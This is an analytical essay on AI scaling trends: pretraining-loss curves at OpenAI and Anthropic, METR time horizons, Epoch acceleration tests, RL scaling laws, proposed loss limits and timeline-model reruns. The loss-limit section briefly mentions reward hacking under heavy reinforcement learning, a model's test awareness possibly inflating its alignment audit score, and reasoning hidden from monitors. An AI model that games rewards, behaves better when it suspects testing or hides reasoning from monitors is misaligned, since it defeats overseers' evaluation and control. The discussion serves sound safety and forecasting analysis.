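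The forecast date depends heavily on which segment a forecaster extends. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, loss would reach that range in April or May 2027 at the steep rate, but between August 2029 and July 2030 at the old rate.

### What an unchanged exponent would require

Under a standard scaling law, we would expect the loss to fall by less each year, because steady growth in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by a constant percentage. For example, a reducible loss of 0.40 that falls 11% a year drops by 0.044 in the first year but only 0.028 in the fifth.

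A higher exponent alone is very unlikely to have caused the bend. If effective compute had grown at a constant rate throughout, the exponent would have had to rise at least sevenfold. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, even the move from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent only 1.4-fold.

Faster growth in effective compute could have produced the bend without any change in the exponent. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from 0.90, roughly its level before the break, to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The loss floor for this code is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values.

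| Assumed floor | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 190 times | 14 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 5,100 times | 71 times | 17 times |

The answers range from threefold to more than five-thousandfold. Nobody can calculate an exponent from these losses without figures for compute, efficiency gains and the loss floor.

### Delayed research and larger runs

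The LessWrong user gw thinks the bend came from the end of a long delay in scaling up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, which gw considers common knowledge. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more increase in scale, using computing capacity it had built up but not yet used in a single run.

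The quantities are plausible. If training compute grows fivefold a year, two delayed years account for a factor of 25. Efficiency gains of 2.1-fold a year, the rate in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, contribute another factor of 4.4 over two years. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 110, which is enough for seven of the nine cases in the table. The two exceptions combine an exponent of 0.05 with a floor above zero.

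gw does not claim that this account is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for omitting it. The criticism seems fair, since the account relies mostly on things people already believed about OpenAI. It does leave a good deal to explain, however. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI first returned to the level of its best earlier model and then cut the loss by another 0.115. A backlog of research and unused compute might be large enough for that, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle it.

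If gw is right, the steep segment is temporary. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, loss should fall at a rate set by current growth in compute and current research. Forecasters who extend the rate of 0.156 a year through the late 2020s would be counting the same two years of delayed progress repeatedly.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Anthropic published its own losses in a post by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws. 机器之心 lists these values:

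| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from there to the internal November model. The rate roughly doubled only if that internal model is counted. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, only 0.013 below Mythos Preview.

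Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis, finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been declining while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. OpenAI's loss barely moved from March 2023 to its last model before the speed-up, then fell 19% between o3 and its internal model. Anthropic's fell 20% from March 2023 to April 2026, then 10% from Mythos Preview onwards. Over the whole period, Anthropic's loss fell more, by 28% against OpenAI's 20%. These percentages adjust for the labs' different units, but not for their different test data.

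This pattern favours gw's account. A sudden advance shared by the whole industry should have bent both curves about equally, whereas a delay at one company would mainly bend that company's curve. The evidence is still weak, because there are only two curves and they were measured on different text.

### Faster algorithmic progress

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, according to 机器之心. Compute would still matter because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need a lot of it.

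Anthropic's loss could therefore fall without very large runs, so algorithmic progress plausibly explains part of OpenAI's bend too, though Kaplan's figures cover only Claude. The figures also don't show whether the scaling exponent changed, because a run can stay below 10^26 FLOP whether or not the savings grow with scale.

AI systems may have sped up the research itself. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would put the largest effect after the bend, but AI could have made a smaller contribution in 2026. There is little public evidence on how large any contribution was. METR's evaluators had access to confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most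 informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

### The tokenizer and the test text

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible because OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

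One possible cause is a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. If tokens became 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 in the old units. That would remove part of the plateau, and so part of the contrast with 2026. The recent fall would remain if the models before and after it share a tokenizer.

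The small test set is probably less of a problem. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and much of that error cancels in comparisons between models. Random noise is unlikely to produce a fall of 15%.

The objection that the loss was measured on code is harder to dismiss. Ivanov describes a critique by Ord that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, which would make them look better on this test. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may still improve pretraining. A developer who raised that share could lower the loss on code without using more compute, changing the scaling exponent or improving the model on other kinds of text.

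Ivanov's own measurements are somewhat reassuring. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and which one was used hardly affected the relation between loss and capability. However, the sample included no OpenAI models, and a strong correlation across models doesn't rule out a bend that is sharper on code than on other text.

### Why capability indexes show no matching break

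If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should make their scores rise faster. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index has a break in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration in the Epoch index to April 2024, but OpenAI's loss was flat at the time.

On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At the same ratio of points to loss, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the score by about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, from 149 to 176.4. One pair of models is a poor basis for this estimate, but the result agrees with METR's observation that the indexes did not accelerate along with the fall in loss.

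On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Pretraining loss measures only next-token prediction, while the indexes let models vary how they use output tokens, so their scores depend on both abilities. OpenAI's models may have advanced mainly through better use of output tokens while the loss was flat, and relied more on better prediction in 2026. The index scores could then rise steadily even though the rate of improvement in prediction changed.

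OpenAI's earlier models fit the first half of this account. o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with GPT-4o's 127. The second half needs more evidence, because it implies that gains from using output tokens slowed around when loss began to fall faster. METR published the explanation as a research note, a format that gets less review than its reports and does not necessarily represent the organization's view.

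Researchers could test the hypothesis by making models answer immediately, with no tokens for reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores should improve faster after early 2026 than before. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, as their loss falls. That finding hints at faster improvement but doesn't yet show that it began in early 2026.

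### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Raschka's request for the losses plotted against training FLOP would help to show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To find out whether the exponent changed, OpenAI would need to take the training recipe from before the bend and the one from after it, train several sizes of model with each, and compare their losses on the same text. Pilot runs from the development of the two models might already be enough. The explanations predict different results:

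| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | Both recipes lie on one curve, with the newer models further along it |
| Better methods, same exponent | The new recipe saves the same share of compute at every scale |
| Higher exponent | The share of compute saved grows with scale |
| More code in training | The advantage shrinks on text other than code |

More than one of these explanations could be true, so the comparison should cover a wide range of compute and several kinds of text. Reporting loss per character or per byte would remove the tokenizer problem, and publishing a fitted loss floor would also help.

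Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish similar data for a different reason. Savings that grow with scale can distort a company's estimate of its own algorithmic progress. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. Compute does not grow much in that time, so the distortion would be small. Even so, a company could not estimate the exponent from these measurements unless it repeated the comparison at several scales.

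### Limits set by loss

Pachocki published the curve partly to propose a way of slowing AI development. Companies would agree on levels of loss, along with other measurements, and promise not to go below each level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki argues that loss summarizes a wide range of abilities, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

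A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute because regulators can set it without knowing the scaling exponent. To choose a compute limit, they have to predict how capable a model trained with that much compute will be, and the answer changes whenever the exponent or the efficiency of training improves. A loss limit accounts for these improvements automatically. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which most of this year's Claude models fall below. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. Regulators would still need the exponent, or at least the trend rate, to predict when models would reach a loss limit. Models could reach a limit of 0.70 within five months on the steep trend but only after almost three years on the old one.

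The weak point of a limit on loss is the link from loss to capability. In a passage that Faisal quotes, Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Among the open-weight reasoning models Ivanov studied, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not confident that it would hold, especially if developers moved all their effort to other stages of training.

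Developers could also raise the measured loss without making the final model less useful, by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so Kaplan expects developers to lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think that competent auditors would catch anything so crude, but that it may often be unclear what counts as cheating.

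Kaplan also objects that a limit could make models less safe by pushing developers towards small pretrained models and very heavy reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its score. However, models with lower loss may do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it, which is also a safety risk.

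Kaplan would combine several measures rather than set one limit on loss. Loss would serve as an early warning, alongside capability scores after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the results.

Larsen and colleagues still favour even a simple loss limit, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the rules later. They would much prefer one that also restricted research on better pretraining algorithms. Otherwise companies would keep finding improvements they were not allowed to use, and loss could fall very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. If gw's explanation of the bend is right, something similar has already happened by accident at OpenAI, which made little progress in pretraining for two years and then saw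 loss fall rapidly when it finally used its accumulated research and compute.

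## The faster capability trends since reasoning models

The main capability indexes sped up about two years before OpenAI's loss did in early 2026, and they did not speed up again with it. Their change came around the time developers began to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. These indexes plot scores against dates, so the change is a break in the trend rate. A forecaster extending METR's time horizons has to choose between the older and newer rates, and after two years the two forecasts differ about elevenfold.

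### From seven months to four

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty in human time, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

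METR's original report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August the pace looked faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and re-estimated the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

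The table starts from a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 320 hours |
| 3.5 months | 11-fold | 116-fold | 580 hours |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold | 1,280 hours |

The horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 35 months at the original rate and after 18 months at twice that rate. If the doubling time were 3.5 months for two years and then returned to seven months, every later milestone would still come two years sooner, because those two years would produce as much growth as four years at the old rate.

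A forecast based largely on the older rate looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative.

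The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with the five hours of Opus 4.5, that allows for anything from almost no progress to a doubling every three weeks. METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

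*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November 2026 and added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. The article mentions a doubling time of four months, which matches METR's estimate for models from 2024 and 2025, but wrongly attributes it to the original plot, which showed seven months.

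### Eight curves for four metrics

A faster recent trend could be noise, or part of a curve that had been steepening all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested these possibilities on four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with no outside tools.

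The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The six in between were a line with at most one break, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and four smooth curves that steepen with time. The researchers compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each one to the earliest results, scoring its predictions of later ones, then adding one more result and repeating. Their main score was the average error over the next six months.

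Progress on the ECI, time horizons and maths had clearly sped up relative to a single line through the data since 2023. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These results held under four ways of choosing which models to include. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed one.

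Epoch AI could not settle on one curve because, on each metric, several other steepening curves fit the data nearly as well as the best one. METR had found in March 2025 that steady exponential growth fit its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison included only the earliest reasoning models.

A six-month test is too short to distinguish such curves. Suppose the doubling time was eight months two years ago and is four months now. The next table extends four curves for the logarithm of the horizon, all with today's growth rate. The first is a straight line, which treats the change as a single past break. The other three also match the growth rate of two years ago.

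| Curve | Growth in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at today's rate | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Quadratic | 3.0-fold | 10-fold | 181-fold |
| Exponential | 3.1-fold | 12-fold | 403-fold |
| Hyperbola | 3.2-fold | 14-fold | 1,211-fold |

After six months the fastest curve is 13% above the slowest, a far smaller difference than the uncertainty in a single recent horizon. After two years it is 19 times higher, and after 4.8 years it reaches infinity. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much better than the evidence for any formula for extrapolating it.

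### One speed-up per company

A frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead, so it can bend when only one company speeds up. In late 2026, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024, that the slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Anthropic's models improved slightly faster than OpenAI's before either change and again after both, which let Anthropic catch up.

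On this account, each company sped up once, to at most about twice its earlier rate. A forecaster who multiplied the two reported breaks together would wrongly expect progress at four times the original rate.

METR measured the second of these breaks from inside Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR warned that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth, could have inflated the estimate. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been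 surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. METR had ruled out a jump alone. The difference between dprkay's factor of 1.63 and METR's 1.9 is fairly small over a short forecast. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break. Applying dprkay's factor to the same earlier slope would lower the forecast after two years by about eight points.

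METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, though it was very uncertain and had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because the agents were not yet good enough, so a doubling of this size evidently does not require their help.

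METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That weakens explanations based on larger budgets, but a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute faster. METR's other finding, that causes unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, fits nostalgebraist's account reasonably well. Both explanations could be partly right.

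The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late switch to a new training method happens once, and the trend should then hold steady or slow down. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend should keep steepening. Mowshowitz takes the second view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, possibly less than a year away. Two years of data on the new trend at a single company would help decide between the explanations, but Anthropic has had only one year.

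### Reinforcement learning and reasoning as new inputs

The usual explanation for the 2024 break is that developers found new ways to use compute. One is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to use long chains of reasoning. Developers can then improve the answers further by letting the model generate more tokens, which adds to the compute needed for each use rather than for training.

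The clearest example is GPT-4o and o3, which had almost identical pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. Judging by GPT-4.5, whose higher score came with a lower loss, the loss would otherwise have had to fall by about 0.06 to produce the same gain, which would have taken nearly three years at OpenAI's rate of progress before 2026. A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed the whole gain, even though the pretraining exponent had not changed.

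A new input can change the slope of a capability trend simply because it starts small. Suppose a developer's reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute and grows a hundredfold a year, while pretraining compute grows fivefold. The two are equal after about a year and a half. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total compute budget, so its growth drops from two orders of magnitude a year to about 0.7. Capability gains would speed up while reinforcement learning was small enough to expand quickly and slow down once it took up a large share of the budget.

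Reinforcement learning also has a different kind of scaling curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study it. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 0.8, the gains would be:

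| Compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 98% |

Nearly three-quarters of the gain falls within two orders of magnitude of compute. Well beyond the midpoint, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law with exponent B, so the ceiling corresponds to the irreducible loss in pretraining. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the steep middle would greatly overestimate the gain from the next hundredfold increase in compute.

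The curve can be quite predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted the results up to 100,000, though that is only a doubling. They also found that some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling while others only helped the model approach it sooner, and that a larger model had a higher ceiling.

The frontier can keep rising after one curve saturates, because each fit describes only one model, one recipe and one set of problems. When developers start again with a better pretrained model or harder problems, they begin a new curve, and the frontier follows the best of these curves. How long it keeps rising at the faster rate depends on how often developers can find new curves, which a fit to any single run can't show.

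Epoch AI's results partly support the explanation. The three metrics that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML, which showed no break, allows only five submissions, a setting that developers have not emphasized in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's separate analysis of the ECI put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Developers may have used some reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they trained models to reason at length, or the estimated date may be off by a few months.

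Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning model" is not a clean category. Reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and spending on inference all increased over the same few months. Comparing release dates can show that progress sped up around then, but not how much each of the three contributed.

### Whether the unit creates the break

A time horizon converts an AI's ability into human hours, and a fault in the conversion could bend the trend when ability had grown steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the conversion using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is:

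log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the human time for the task, β is a constant and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of f from the data, using a smooth curve that can only rise.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was only slightly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

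A flat stretch like this can create a break in the trend. Suppose ability grows at a constant rate, and the horizon doubles every seven months where f has its normal slope. If the slope between 2 and 30 minutes were a fifth of normal, the horizon would cross that range in five and a half months instead of 27. On a chart of horizons measured with the true conversion, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown.

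METR's published chart largely avoids this problem, more or less by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fuller model, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Because the straight-line method uses results from tasks of every length, the flat stretch barely affects its estimate of ability. METR's chart is closer to a chart of ability with its axis labeled in hours, so an acceleration on it is unlikely to come from the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

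The ability scale has no natural unit either. A step on it is a fixed change in the odds of success on METR's mix of tasks, and a different scale could stretch or compress the recent part of the trend. The ECI also shows a break, but this offers only some reassurance because Epoch AI builds that index with a similar statistical method. There is almost no evidence about the shape of f for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If f became steep there, horizons could appear to stall while ability kept growing at the same rate.

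Human completion times are another source of error. METR typically has about four human attempts per task and averages only the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

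This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A 10% error in the doubling time is also small compared with the change under dispute. If the central estimate is four months, a 10% error either way would put growth over two years between 44-fold and 102-fold, compared with 11-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

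ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary engineer would need. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 1-hour tasks. Going from the 1-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would then be five doublings instead of four. Correcting the human times would shorten a measured doubling time of 4 months to 3.2, making recent progress look faster.

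### The same trend outside the benchmarks

All these checks rely on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than under automatic scoring.

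*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from the ECI gave frontier models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam's central estimates were about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated figure was 133 and 177 times as long. Some of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

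A far shorter time horizon on messy work would not by itself undermine a forecast of the trend, since that horizon could still double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But four months at one company is a short record, and an 80% threshold is sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

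METR's November results agree with Naam's on work that is hard to check. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no long series of past scores, so forecasters can't yet tell whether progress on them has sped up. For now, the faster doubling time is a reasonable basis for forecasts about software and mathematics, but forecasters who apply it to research as a whole are assuming a speedup that nobody has measured across research.

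## What changed assumptions do to published timelines

Several published models forecast a date from a scaling exponent or a trend rate, and their developers and outsiders have rerun them with different inputs. In Epoch AI's Direct Approach, correcting the Chinchilla values moved the median date by ten years, while making the performance threshold ten times stricter moved it by 24 years. In the AI Futures Project's model, the date depends far more on the shape of the time-horizon curve than on the threshold.

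### From reducible loss to a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out the method behind the Direct Approach. They assume that if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The reverse is not true, since a program can play superb Go in a recognizably inhuman way. They therefore treat their answer as an upper bound on the compute required.

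The judge starts with even odds and reads until 90% sure whether a human or the model wrote the text. Each token gives an ideal judge R units of evidence on average, in natural logarithms, where R is the reducible loss. Reaching 90% confidence takes about 1.76 units on average. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so they need more text by a slowdown factor s:

k = 1.76 × s / R

Here k is the number of tokens the judge has to read. For Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of about 0.25, an ideal judge would need 7 tokens. With Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53, a human judge would need about 370.

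The median of Epoch AI's default threshold is about 21,000 tokens, so the reducible loss R has to fall to 0.0044, a 56-fold cut from Chinchilla's level. With the original Chinchilla exponents, that takes about 10^35 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla used. An R of 0.0044 is also too small to measure, because the standard error of the irreducible loss in the refitted law is 0.03, about seven times as large.

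Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then moves the compute requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. It also assigns less probability to requirements near the size of existing training runs, since those runs did not produce transformative AI.

To get a date, the model multiplies spending on the largest run by the compute each dollar buys and by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It caps spending at a median of about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion for one run, which is 2,700 times the 2023 starting figure. It caps algorithmic gains at a median of a little over five orders of magnitude. As spending and algorithmic gains approach these limits, further growth has to come mostly from better hardware and a larger world economy, so each extra order of magnitude in the product takes longer than the last.

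### Rerunning the Direct Approach

The default median was 2036 in 2023, 2033 in the interactive version that outsiders tested in May 2024, and 2029 in the results Epoch AI now displays. The published change log lists higher growth rates for spending and algorithmic progress, a bug fix and the upper-bound adjustment, but no change to the scaling exponents.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tests changes to the inputs themselves. The researchers could not edit the scaling law in the interactive model, so they used Epoch AI's Python notebook for that test. The notebook has different assumptions and a later starting median, so its shift in years is only roughly comparable with the others. In the middle column, the first row is the notebook's own figure, and the other rows are calculated from the formula above, before the upper-bound adjustment.

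| Change | Effect on compute required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted Chinchilla values | about 100 times less | 2054 to 2044 |
| Slowdown of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | about 300 times more | 2033 to 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2–5 | about 100 million times more | 2033 to 2076 |
| Ten times as much text needed to convince the judge | about 3 million times more | 2033 to 2057 |

The refit raises the compute needed to reach most fixed losses, but it makes the Direct Approach's forecast date earlier because that method's target is a fixed distance above the irreducible loss. According to the formula, the steeper exponent accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction in required compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the higher irreducible loss, which leaves less reducible loss to remove. In the notebook, the refit also raised the probability of transformative AI by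 2030 from 10% to 19%. Restoring the five excluded training runs made the dates much earlier still.

Changing the threshold shifts the timelines a lot because the scaling exponent is small. Making a judge read ten times as much text requires a tenfold cut in reducible loss, which takes a large increase in compute when the exponent is small. Changing the slowdown factor has a similar effect, because a judge who notices more of the evidence can catch a better model. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the required length of text might be a larger uncertainty than the scaling law, and they described an experiment to measure the slowdown. Epoch AI took its defaults for the text length and the slowdown from internal polls.

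Convergence Analysis found much smaller shifts when it relaxed the inputs. The earliest median it could produce was 2025, partly because the model assumes transformative AI has not yet arrived. An error of the same size can therefore delay the forecast by decades but bring it forward by only a few years.

### The forecasting tournament

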